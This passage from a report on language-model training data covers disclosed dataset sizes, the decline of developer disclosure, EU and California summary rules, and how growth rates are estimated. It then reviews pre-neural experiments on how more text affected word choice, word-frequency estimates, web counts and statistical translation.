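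Recent totals are also hard to compare. Motif 3's developers count 12.5 trillion tokens with their own tokenizer and estimate that the same text would exceed 15 trillion with any other tokenizer they tried. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion from a second, stricter selection of text that the model had already trained on. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Kimi K2 had already been trained on about 15.5 trillion, for a total of roughly 31 trillion, though an unknown part may be repeated.

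The table gives developers' own figures where they exist. In the dataset size column, "not separate" means that the developer reported only the number of tokens used in training, not the amount of distinct text.

| Model | Date | Dataset size | Tokens seen | Main sources | Basis of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (large) | Oct 2013 | 33 billion words | unknown | Google's own text collection | Reported |
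| Cambridge LSTM | Dec 2015 | 0.93 million | many passes | Newspaper articles (Penn Treebank) | Reported |
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 390 billion words | unknown | Sentences with translations | Estimated |
| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | about 1 billion words | 100 passes | Unpublished books | Reported approximately |
| BERT | Oct 2018 | 3.3 billion words | about 130 billion | Books, Wikipedia | Reported |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | about 10 billion | unknown | Pages linked from Reddit | Estimated from reported gigabytes |
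| T5 | Oct 2019 | about 190 billion | about 1 trillion | Common Crawl (C4) | Estimated from reported gigabytes |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 499 billion | 300 billion | Common Crawl, Reddit links, books, Wikipedia | Reported |
| mT5 | Oct 2020 | 6.3 trillion | about 1 trillion | Common Crawl in 101 languages | Reported |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 2.35 trillion | 1.4 trillion | Web, books, news, code | Reported |
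| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | Common Crawl, code, Wikipedia, books | Reported |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 4.9 trillion words | unknown | Undisclosed | Estimated |
| Pythia | Apr 2023 | just over 300 billion | 300 billion | The Pile | Reported |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | not separate | over 15 trillion | Public web text, code | Reported |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | not separate | 36 trillion | Web, PDF documents, synthetic text | Reported |
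| Trinity Large | 2026 | not separate | 17 trillion | Web, synthetic text | Reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | not separate | 33 trillion | Web, scientific papers, technical reports | Reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | more than 10 trillion | unknown | Common Crawl, own crawler, partners, users, synthetic text | Reported as a range |

The estimates for GNMT and GPT-4 come from Epoch AI, whose table mixes words with tokens. It lists Llama 2-7B at 1.5 trillion and Llama 2-70B at 2 trillion, although Meta trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens. The first figure is evidently a word count, converted at 0.75 words per token. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion matches 499 billion tokens converted at the same rate.

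Epoch AI's largest figure, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, is much further off than its others. OpenAI, which released the model for download in August 2025, said only that it had used trillions of tokens. Epoch AI appears to have calculated the figure from training compute. The model uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, and dividing Epoch AI's compute figure of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times that number gives 160 trillion tokens. Such a calculation counts repeated text as new data and includes any compute that OpenAI spent on later stages of training, so the result is very weak evidence that OpenAI had a corpus of that size.

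### The end of disclosure

OpenAI stopped disclosing the details of its training data before Google did. Its GPT-3 paper had listed every source with its token count and its share of the training. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the dataset's size and makeup, the number of parameters and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. Google had reported 780 billion training tokens for PaLM in 2022 but gave no figure for PaLM 2 in May 2023. CNBC soon reported a figure of 3.6 trillion, based on internal documents. Google has also withheld token counts for its Gemini models, but it continued to publish them for some of its smaller, downloadable models, such as Gemma 3.

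Meta became vague about the sources of its training data in 2023, but it continued to publish token totals up to Llama 4. The LLaMA paper had named Books3, a part of the Pile that consisted of pirated books, and authors who sued Meta in July 2023 used the paper as evidence. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it gave the number of tokens but described the sources only as publicly available data. Meta has not said that the lawsuits influenced this, though the legal risk is an obvious reason to say less.

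The system cards that accompany Anthropic's Claude models describe the kinds of training data without giving amounts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 Claude 4 card, which mentions public web pages, data from other companies, paid contractors and consenting users, and text generated at Anthropic. Anthropic still calls the data a "proprietary mix" of such sources in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

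Chinese developers of downloadable models have been more willing to give token totals, but this may be changing. Moonshot gave a total for Kimi K2, but a year later, in July 2026, it did not publish one for Kimi K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. DeepSeek still reports how many tokens it used, but it names no datasets in its paper and describes the pre-training text in its model card only as public and licensed data.

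### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before that date, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

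Few of the largest developers complied before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form by March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before fines became possible.

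OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens and names Common Crawl as a source. It also lists pages from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, material from partners, conversations of ChatGPT users who have not opted out, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It dates the crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so the oldest pages probably came from someone else's archive, but the company doesn't explain the earlier date.

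Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same box ticked and also names Common Crawl. Anthropic's crawler has collected pages since March 2024, and some of the text comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books that the company scanned. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no public dataset and refers only to material from sectors such as education, government, law and research.

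The size ranges reveal very little about these models. *EU AI Act*, Maynard's collection of the published summaries, also lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top range. Llama 3 would have belonged there in April 2024. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a model with only 3 billion parameters is in the top range too. The middle range is even broader and would include both GPT-1 and Llama 2, whose training sets differ by a factor of about 2,000. A reader can conclude that GPT-6 Astra had at least two thirds as much training text as Llama 3, but not whether it had 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

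The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries it found and 46 models that should have one but apparently do not. OpenAI's text models receive a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's receive a C and a D+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab objects that developers who name Common Crawl do not specify which monthly crawls they used, so nobody can check whether a given page was included. It also found that no developer had listed the websites its own crawler visited, although the form calls for them. In late August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

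Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation on the training data of systems released since the start of 2022, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets (California Legislature, 2024). One of the summary's 12 items is the number of data points, which a developer may give as a general range (PlainStamp, *California AB 2013*). OpenAI posted a short summary that addresses all 12 items, and Anthropic posted a more structured one (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). Both described their data broadly and left out details of particular datasets (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it threatens trade secrets and is too vague because it doesn't define terms such as "data point". *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*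 cites legal commentators who think the trade-secret argument is weaker now that two competitors have complied without revealing anything sensitive.

Developers with smaller training sets have documented them much more fully. The French company Pleias has the highest grades on the AI Accountability Lab's list. Its researchers led the work on a training set of about 2 trillion tokens, all from text that is out of copyright or under permissive licences. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) call it the largest open dataset for pre-training. It has about an eighteenth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

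## How fast training sets have grown

Three published estimates of the growth of language models' training sets range from 1.7 to 3.7 times a year. Over ten years, the lowest rate would multiply the size of a training set by about 160 and the highest by about 480,000. All three use Epoch AI's database, so they differ because the researchers included different models and years.

### How researchers fit a growth rate

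Researchers estimate the growth rate from the publication dates and dataset sizes of a collection of models. They take the base-10 logarithm of each size, which turns 1 billion tokens into 9 and 1 trillion into 12. If sizes grow by the same factor every year, these logarithms lie along a straight line when plotted against the date. Linear regression finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. Its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year. A slope of 0.38 means that sizes multiply by 10 to the power of 0.38, or about 2.4, each year.

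Researchers use the bootstrap to see how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. From a sample of 80 models, a program draws 80 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models come up several times and others not at all. The program fits a line to this new sample, then repeats the procedure many times. The 95 percent interval is the range covered by the middle 95 percent of the slopes.

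This interval reflects only sampling error. If the database lacks a certain kind of model, or has many sizes wrong in the same direction, every new sample will have the same fault, and the interval can be narrow around a wrong rate.

### The published rates

| Estimate | Language models | Years covered | OOM a year (95% interval) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 79 | 1990–2022 | 0.22 (0.18–0.28) | 1.7 times | 16 months |
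| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 version | about 80 | 2010–2024 | 0.38 (0.27–0.48) | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| Epoch AI, later data page | 199 in its table | 2010–2025 | 0.57 (none given) | 3.7 times | 6 months |

The 2022 estimate comes from a study of over 200 models, most of which worked with images, speech, games or other data. The study's language trend starts in 1990, so it includes two decades when training sets were small and grew slowly. Villalobos and colleagues started in 2010, which probably explains most of the difference between their rate and the earlier one.

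Epoch AI doesn't explain how it calculated the rate of 3.7 times a year, but it probably fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all 199 entries in its table, which gives the same figure. Ending that fit in December 2023 lowers the rate to 3.1 times, so the models released since then account for roughly half of the gap between 2.4 and 3.7. The rest presumably comes from the selection of models. Villalobos and colleagues kept only large language models, about 80 in all, whereas Epoch AI's table has 166 entries from 2010 to 2023 and includes translation systems, question-answering programs and models that combine text with images.

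There appears to be no newer rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute, chips and model performance but none for datasets. The table behind the 3.7 figure ends in August 2025.

### The choice of start date

A simpler method uses only two training sets, dividing the later size by the earlier one and taking the nth root, where n is the number of years between them. The BNC of 1994 holds about 125 million tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. That is 288,000 times as many after 31 years, an average growth factor of 1.5 a year. BERT's training set of October 2018 had 3.3 billion words, or about 4.1 billion tokens. Qwen3's was 8,700 times as large six and a half years later, an average growth factor of 4 a year.

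Other starting points give an even wider range of rates.

| Starting point | Size in tokens | Years to Qwen3 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNC, 1994 | 125 million | 31 | 1.5 times |
| Largest n-gram model of Brants and colleagues, 2007 | 2 trillion | 18 | 1.2 times |
| Cambridge model trained on the Penn Treebank, 2015 | 0.93 million | 9.4 | 6.5 times |
| BERT, 2018 | 4.1 billion | 6.5 | 4.0 times |
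| T5, 2019 | 190 billion | 5.5 | 2.6 times |
| mT5, 2020 | 6.3 trillion | 4.5 | 1.5 times |

Growth rates are high when calculated from neural models whose developers used little text, such as BERT, and low when calculated from the BNC or the largest collections of their time. Both calculations are correct, so a writer can make growth look explosive or steady by choosing the starting point.

The comparison with BERT also mixes two quantities. Alibaba's 36 trillion is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, but BERT's 4.1 billion is the size of its dataset. BERT processed 130 billion tokens in training, and starting from that figure lowers the growth to 2.4 times a year.

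A regression uses all the models, so it depends less on any single one, but its result still depends on the start date. A line fitted to the 45 entries in Epoch AI's table from 2010 to 2017 shows no growth, while one fitted to the 154 entries since 2018 rises by a factor of 5.7 a year. The rate of 3.7 averages these two periods and describes neither well.

### Which models count as notable

The flat period and part of the later growth result from how models are selected for the table. Under the rules on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations or achieved the best result of its time on a recognised benchmark. Staff can also add models at their discretion. The database's main page puts the citation threshold at 1,000, so the rules may have changed. A benchmark counts as recognised if, for example, it has 100 citations. The Penn Treebank easily meets that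 threshold, so a university model trained on 930,000 tokens could qualify as notable in 2016.

Recent models are more likely to qualify through cost, because a small but influential model from 2025 has had little time to collect 5,000 citations. The cost threshold is a million dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher, and expensive language models nearly always have large training sets. Early entries therefore include many small academic models, while recent ones are mostly large commercial models. This shift raises the fitted growth rate even if no developer uses more text.

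Of the 154 entries since 2018, 27 match the size of one of the three small public sets (the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103), and all 27 date from June 2022 or earlier. Without them, the growth rate since 2018 falls from 5.7 to 3.5 times a year. Removing all 39 such entries from the whole table lowers the rate since 2010 from 3.7 to 3.2 times a year. With the small sets removed, the two rates are close, so the choice of start date matters much less.

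The 2022 study's sample missed most of the small training sets used after 2016. Virtually every notable language model in its data from those years had more than 100 million words of training text. Epoch AI's researchers suggested that new model designs might be the reason, but warned that the sample was small. The current table has 24 entries from 2017 or later with fewer than 100 million data points.

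Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 the full database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 131 from 2010 to 2018. Less prominent new models can take months to appear.

### What the entries measure

Some entries in Epoch AI's table give the number of tokens processed in training instead of the size of the dataset. DeepMind took the text for Gopher and Chinchilla from the same collection, but the table lists 300 billion tokens for Gopher and nearly five times as many, 1.4 trillion, for Chinchilla four months later. Google trained two versions of T5 on the same cleaned web text, and the table gives 26 billion for one and 200 billion for the other. For mT5, it gives the 1 trillion tokens processed instead of the 6.3 trillion available.

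The table mixes words and tokens, but this is a less serious problem. If every early entry were in words and every late one in tokens, the mixture would add about 0.12 OOM to the apparent growth over 15 years, or less than 0.01 OOM a year. Whether repeats are counted matters far more, because counting them makes a set used 40 times, like BERT's, 1.6 OOM larger.

Villalobos and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra because the models' training sets were undisclosed. They estimated that training compute of around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided between parameters and text in the proportions that DeepMind recommended with Chinchilla, would imply about 13 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed sets were similar in size, so the researchers argued that the omission had probably not distorted their results much. The argument is reasonable for early 2024, but it assumes that OpenAI and Google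 followed DeepMind's proportions. Epoch AI's later table includes GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion words, or about 6 trillion tokens, less than half the earlier estimate. Epoch AI says in its documentation that even the compute figure for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports.

#### The two gpt-oss entries

Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly not a dataset size. Epoch lists 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a single text dataset for both models.

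The compute calculation that explains the larger entry also fits the smaller one. The smaller model uses 3.61 billion parameters per token, and dividing Epoch AI's compute figure by six times that number gives 25 trillion tokens, about 10 percent above the entry.

The compute figures must be estimates too, because OpenAI disclosed only chip time. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took a little over a tenth as many. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. To match Epoch AI's figure for the larger model, the chips would have had to run at about a third of that speed, which is plausible because Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical. But OpenAI doesn't say which number format it used for pre-training. At 30 to 50 percent of top speed, the same hours would have been enough for about 150 to 245 trillion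 tokens with 8-bit numbers, or about 75 to 120 trillion with 16-bit numbers, which the chips process half as fast. If the hours include later training stages, all these figures are too high.

OpenAI probably processed on the order of 100 trillion tokens to train gpt-oss-120b, which would be several times more than any developer has disclosed, though much of that may have been repeated text. Including this model hardly changes the long-term growth rate, because it is only one of 199, but it has a much larger effect on growth rates measured over a short period.

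### Has growth slowed since 2024?

Epoch AI's table has 33 models from 2024 and 2025. A line fitted to them shows training sets growing by a factor of 3 a year, or 2.4 without gpt-oss-120b. The lower rate is below the factor of 3.5 a year since 2018, excluding the small test sets, but 33 models over 20 months are too few to establish a slowdown. The usual regression error formula gives the lower rate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4, which includes the longer-term rate.

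The totals disclosed in 2026, which are not in the table, are stronger evidence. None exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, so the record grew by a factor of 2.4 from Llama 3 in April 2024 to the autumn of 2026, or 1.4 times a year. At the growth rate given by Villalobos and colleagues, the largest set would now have about 130 trillion tokens, and at 3.7 times a year it would have nearly 400 trillion.

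The growth rate again depends on the start date. From Llama 2, which Meta released nine months before Llama 3, to the current record, growth was 2.4 times a year, the same rate that Villalobos and colleagues found. One could describe the period since 2023 as a burst of unusually fast growth followed by a pause, with an average close to the earlier trend.

Growth also appears to have slowed when each developer's models are compared with its own earlier ones, which avoids the problem of a changing sample. Meta's total rose more than sevenfold between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but only doubled in the following year, even with images and video included in the Llama 4 count. Alibaba went from 3 trillion tokens in November 2023 to 18 trillion ten months later, then doubled that in seven months. DeepSeek used about 15 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 times as many, 33 trillion, for its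 largest V4 model more than a year later, in 2026.

All this evidence comes from developers who publish their totals, and they may not be representative. The size ranges in the EU summaries are too broad to help with the leading closed models. The chip time for gpt-oss-120b suggests that growth may have continued. If OpenAI processed 150 trillion tokens for that model, it processed ten times as many as Meta had for Llama 3 sixteen months earlier, so the number of tokens processed grew about sixfold a year.

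The slowdown in disclosed totals since April 2025 is therefore real, but it may be limited to the companies that disclose them. For the leading closed models, public information is consistent with anything from no growth since 2024 to growth faster than the long-term trend. That range would narrow considerably if one of their developers published token counts for two successive models, especially if it also said how much of the text was repeated.

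## Experiments with more text before neural language models

Growth rates show how fast developers added text, but not how the extra text affected their models. Between 2001 and 2009, several groups tested this effect by varying the amount of text while keeping the task and the test the same. Their programs mostly counted words, so they could process far more text than anyone could then have used to train a neural network.

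### Choosing between confusable words

Banko and Brill ran the best-known of these experiments at Microsoft in 2001, using ten pairs of easily confused words, including "then" and "than", "accept" and "except", "its" and "it's", and "principal" and "principle". Every occurrence of either word in the test text is replaced by a blank, and the program decides which word belongs there. All earlier papers on the task had used less than a million words of training text.

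Banko and Brill compared five learning programs with their standard settings. Two, winnow and the perceptron, give each clue in the surrounding text a weight and adjust the weights after mistakes. A third builds decision trees, and a fourth learns a list of correction rules. Banko and Brill trained the programs on increasing amounts of text, up to a billion words, and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal, which was not among the training sources.

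The fifth learner is memory-based, and the authors called it trivial. It only counts which words appear directly before and after each confusable word. To fill the blank in "taller ___ his brother", it picks whichever of "then" and "than" occurred more often between "taller" and "his" in the training text. If neither occurred there, it picks whichever followed "taller" more often. If neither ever followed "taller", it picks whichever came before "his" more often. If that fails too, it picks the word that is more common overall. More text helps because the first and most specific check succeeds more often.

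Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. One learner could not handle more than 100 million words, but the others were still improving at a billion. The worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best learner with one million. The memory-based learner needed only 10 million words to beat all the others at one million.

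When accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, each gain requires ten times as much additional text as the last. Going from 1 million to 10 million words takes 9 million more, while going from 100 million to 1 billion takes 900 million more. These steady gains must eventually stop, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

Researchers had some reason to think that a million words was enough, because in earlier studies of parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), accuracy seemed to level off at about that size. Banko and Brill got a similar curve when they trained winnow on parts of the Brown corpus. But on an axis marked in equal numbers of words, such a curve can look nearly flat by the end even if every tenfold increase in text brings the same gain. In that case, three quarters of the gain between 100,000 and a million words has arrived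 by 550,000.

The ranking of the learners also changed with the amount of text. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the one that started last improved considerably. Many papers of the time claimed a small advantage for a new method based on less than a million words, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to expect such results to hold on larger corpora.

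### Errors that more text could not fix

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words.

| Type of error | Share | Example from the test | Would more text help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse context: the useful clue never occurred in training | 57% | "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site." | Possibly |
| Ambiguous context: the nearby words fit both choices | 42% | "It's like you're king of the hill." | No |
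| Error in the test text itself | 1% | "its going to be quite a letdown" | No |
| Misleading clue: a word strongly suggests the wrong choice | 0% | None in the sample | No |

If more text had removed every error of the first type, winnow would still have made 43 percent of its remaining mistakes, so even unlimited text would have cut its error rate by little more than half. These shares are rough, since they come from one learner and the paper doesn't give the sample size.

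Better methods could in principle have fixed both main types of error. Banko and Brill suggested grouping related words, so that a program whose training text never had "baseball's" after "it's" could use examples with similar words. Neural language models learn such similarities in training. The ambiguous cases require clues from further away or some understanding of the sentence. In "like you're king", for example, "your" would fit the two neighbouring words just as well. A program that uses only nearby words can't resolve this, however many examples it is trained on.

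### Tasks without free labels

The result was hard to apply to most other language tasks, which needed training text with expensive hand-made labels. Banko and Brill acknowledged this in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), a companion paper that also examined ways to use very large corpora when labels are expensive. Other researchers were already combining a small labelled corpus with a large unlabelled one, but Banko and Brill thought it was unclear whether this helped once a fair amount of labelled text was available.

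A second task gave a similar result without hand-made labels. In 2002 Curran and Moens built a thesaurus automatically by finding words that occur in similar surroundings, and the thesaurus improved significantly when they used a very large corpus.

### Word frequencies that do not settle

That same year, Curran and Osborne published a more sceptical result. In *A very very large corpus doesn’t always yield reliable estimates*, they asked whether a billion words is enough to establish how common a single word is. Word frequency is about the simplest thing to estimate from a corpus, so if that estimate is unreliable, estimates for pairs and longer sequences are doubtful too.

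They joined three collections of newspaper and newswire text, 1.145 billion words in total, without shuffling them. After every 5 million words, they divided each word's frequency so far by its frequency in the whole corpus. If this ratio quickly reached 1 and stayed there, a small corpus would have been enough to estimate that word's frequency.

Very common words such as "the" and "in" were mostly within 10 percent of their final frequency after only 5 million words. Some less common words, such as "bringing" and "form", were also stable. Others, including "speculation", started as much as 50 percent too low, and many of these needed about 800 million words to come within 10 percent. The estimates for some words never settled. "Tightness" was very rare for much of the corpus and then suddenly became popular. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use, and "rebelled" was common at the start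 but hardly appeared again.

The authors attributed this to burstiness, the tendency of a word to occur in clusters. Too few examples cannot be the reason, because "tightness" occurs 2,652 times in the corpus. If those occurrences had been spread at random, an estimate from half the corpus would almost certainly have been within 5 percent of the final figure. Words tied to a news event are common for a few weeks, and writers and editors repeat favourite expressions. The BNC's limits on extracts and authors partly guarded against such clusters.

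Every ratio in the experiment has to end at 1, because the final frequency comes from the same corpus, so some words look more settled than they are. The experiment also joins three collections in order, so some of the jumps may reflect a change of publisher, which would make words look less settled than they are. Shuffling the sentences would have removed most of the instability, but it would also have hidden the problem users face when the next batch of text differs from the last.

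Curran and Osborne concluded that large corpora require more work on statistical models, not less, and suggested making a word's probability depend on the topic. Their result does not contradict Banko and Brill's, because the two experiments measured different things. The overall frequency of "tightness" depends on what the newspapers are covering, but the choice between "then" and "than" after "taller" hardly does. In a 2009 post to a linguists' mailing list, *Corpus size and accuracy of frequency listings*, Osborne stressed that the unstable words were not obscure. Anyone comparing word frequencies between corpora has to account for this instability, however large the corpora are.

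### Noisy web counts and clean BNC counts

Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata tested whether a very large but messy source is better than a small, carefully built one. They used a search engine as a corpus by entering a phrase and taking the number of matching pages as its count. These counts are crude because a search engine ignores punctuation and grammar and counts copies of the same page separately. But the web was already thousands of times larger than the BNC.

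In *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams* (2003), Keller and Lapata obtained web counts for pairs of words, such as an adjective and a noun or a verb and its object. For pairs that occurred in the BNC, the web counts correlated closely with the BNC counts, so they were informative despite the noise. Web counts also predicted how plausible people found a pair, even when the pair was missing from the BNC. For those missing pairs, a noisy count is better than a count of zero, which cannot distinguish a sensible but rare combination from an absurd one.

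Lapata and Keller then compared the web with the BNC on a wider range of tasks, including correcting spelling, choosing between translations and putting adjectives in the right order. On most of these tasks, a simple program that relied only on counts did better with the web than with the BNC, but it generally did worse than the best programs trained on smaller, labelled corpora. They therefore recommended web counts as a baseline for more sophisticated methods to beat, not as a replacement for them.

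Banko and Brill's worst learner overtook the best one with 20 times as much text, but all of that text was labelled, because the task supplied the labels. When the extra text has no labels, thousands of times more of it may not make up for a weaker method.

### Stupid Backoff

Machine translation was the first major application that could use almost unlimited plain text. Translation systems of the time combined two models. To translate a French sentence *f*, a system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The language model estimates P(*e*), which measures how likely *e* is as English, and can be trained on any English text. The translation model estimates P(*f* | *e*), which measures how well the two sentences match in meaning, and needs sentences paired with their translations, which are scarce. Researchers could therefore enlarge the language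 model and leave the rest of the system unchanged, which made translation a good test of how much additional text helped.

The standard Kneser-Ney smoothing was a serious obstacle at this scale. According to Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, Google needed 400 machines for two days to apply it to 31 billion words. For 1.8 trillion tokens, Google used the cheaper Stupid Backoff instead. For a three-word model, its score S for a word *c* after the words *a b* is:

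- S(*c* | *a b*) = count(*a b c*) / count(*a b*), if *a b c* occurs in the corpus
- S(*c* | *a b*) = 0.4 × S(*c* | *b*), if it does not

The score S(*c* | *b*) follows the same rule with one fewer word. If *b c* is missing too, the program takes *c*'s share of all words in the corpus and multiplies by 0.4 again. The patent application by Brants and colleagues also covers versions where the penalty depends on the sequence's length or is tuned to improve translations.

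Suppose that "green porcelain" occurs 200 times in a corpus, followed 10 times by "vase" and never by "teapot". "Vase" then scores 10/200, or 0.05. For "teapot", the program drops "green" and uses the counts for "porcelain" alone. If "porcelain" occurs 10,000 times and "teapot" follows it 500 times, the share is 0.05, which the penalty reduces to a score of 0.02. The system would rank "green porcelain vase" higher but could still choose "green porcelain teapot" if the French sentence clearly referred to a teapot.

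The scores add up to more than 1 because the shares of the words that followed "green porcelain" already total 1, and the method then gives "teapot" an extra 0.02. This matters less as the corpus grows, since fewer sequences are missing and the program backs off less often. That is probably why Brants and colleagues saw the gap to Kneser-Ney smoothing narrow with more text.

### Translation quality per doubling of text

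Google measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores a system's output from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with translations by people. Each doubling of the news text used for the language model added about 0.5 points, while each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15.

At these rates, a gain of one point takes four times as much news text or about a hundred times as much web text. News text probably helped more because it resembled the material the systems had to translate. Developers who ran out of news text could still improve their systems with web pages. The amount of text alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps, even when the task and method stay the same.

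Heafield and colleagues later got a gain of similar size with different software. They added a language model built from 126 billion tokens of web text to three translation systems that had used 7 billion tokens of English. Each system improved by 0.8 points, with French to English rising from 32.6 to 33.4. The English text had grown 19-fold, or just over four doublings, so the gain was about 0.19 points per doubling. The comparison is approximate because the team added the new language model alongside the old one instead of replacing it. Later experiments with Common Crawl text improved translation into several languages by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

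These gains per doubling are small, but they made a strong impression when Google first presented them together. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk at a translation workshop by Franz Och, who led the work at Google. He showed a bar chart in which the score rose with every increase in training text, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. According to the paper, the audience was visibly shaken, and researchers feared that years of their work had become irrelevant. This account relies on the memory of one of the paper's authors, who attended the talk, but the slide, titled "More data is better data", survives.

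University groups could not match Google's computing power at first. Saphra and colleagues report that large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group won with modest hardware and efficient software that Heafield had helped write. By then, Google had to double its text again for another gain, which gave rivals time to catch up.

### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

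In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, turned this experience into a general argument in their essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that computers had become good at translation and speech recognition sooner than at tasks that look simpler, such as labelling parts of speech, because people translate documents and transcribe speech every day for their own purposes. That routine work provides large numbers of examples, whereas people label parts of speech only for research. The researchers advised others to look for tasks that already have such examples and to use available text instead of waiting for labels.

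They also argued that simple models with a lot of data do better than elaborate models with less. Language consists largely of rare cases that matter little individually but are very common together. A model built on general rules tends to miss them, whereas a large table of counts can store each one. They therefore thought that Google's trillion-word collection, which was a million times larger than the Brown corpus, was more useful despite its spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

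Google's speech recognition work supports the point about rare cases. Chelba's *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (2017) compares versions of a three-word model by perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely candidates for the next word (lower is better). The model's perplexity was 132 with all 7.7 billion of its word sequences and 190 when it was cut to 15 million.

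The claim about simple models is weaker than it sounds because it compares methods trained on different amounts of text. When Banko and Brill trained their learners on the same billion words, the simplest performed worst. Better methods also improved language models considerably when the text stayed the same. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined several known improvements and lowered the perplexity of a standard three-word model by 38 to 50 percent, depending on the amount of training text. Chelba reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a five-word model with Kneser-Ney smoothing and 51.3 for a recurrent neural network on a public benchmark of about a billion words, a reduction of 24 percent. However, the network had about 11 times as many parameters, and an even larger model based on word sequences with gaps reached 52.9.

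Neural translation was a harder test of the argument, because a large improvement came from a new method after a decade of small gains from more text. Neural systems began to win the field's annual competitions around 2015, and in 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based system with one. A neural system uses the whole source sentence and can apply what it has learned about one word to similar words, so it can deal with both main kinds of error that Banko and Brill had found.

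Halevy, Norvig and Pereira were wrong if they meant that counting word sequences would be enough. But they were right that it helps to use the text people already produce, and later neural models relied on such text even more than Google's translation system had. They were also largely right to doubt the elaborate models of their day. Saphra and colleagues note that researchers spent years adding grammar and meaning to phrase-based translation, and that Google's system was still a phrase table when the company retired it. Neural networks succeeded where those additions had failed because they learned patterns of grammar and meaning from the text. Researchers had tried them in translation as early as 2006, but few others took up the idea until about 2014, when graphics chips had made it practical to train them on large amounts of text.

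## Experiments that measure how loss falls with more data

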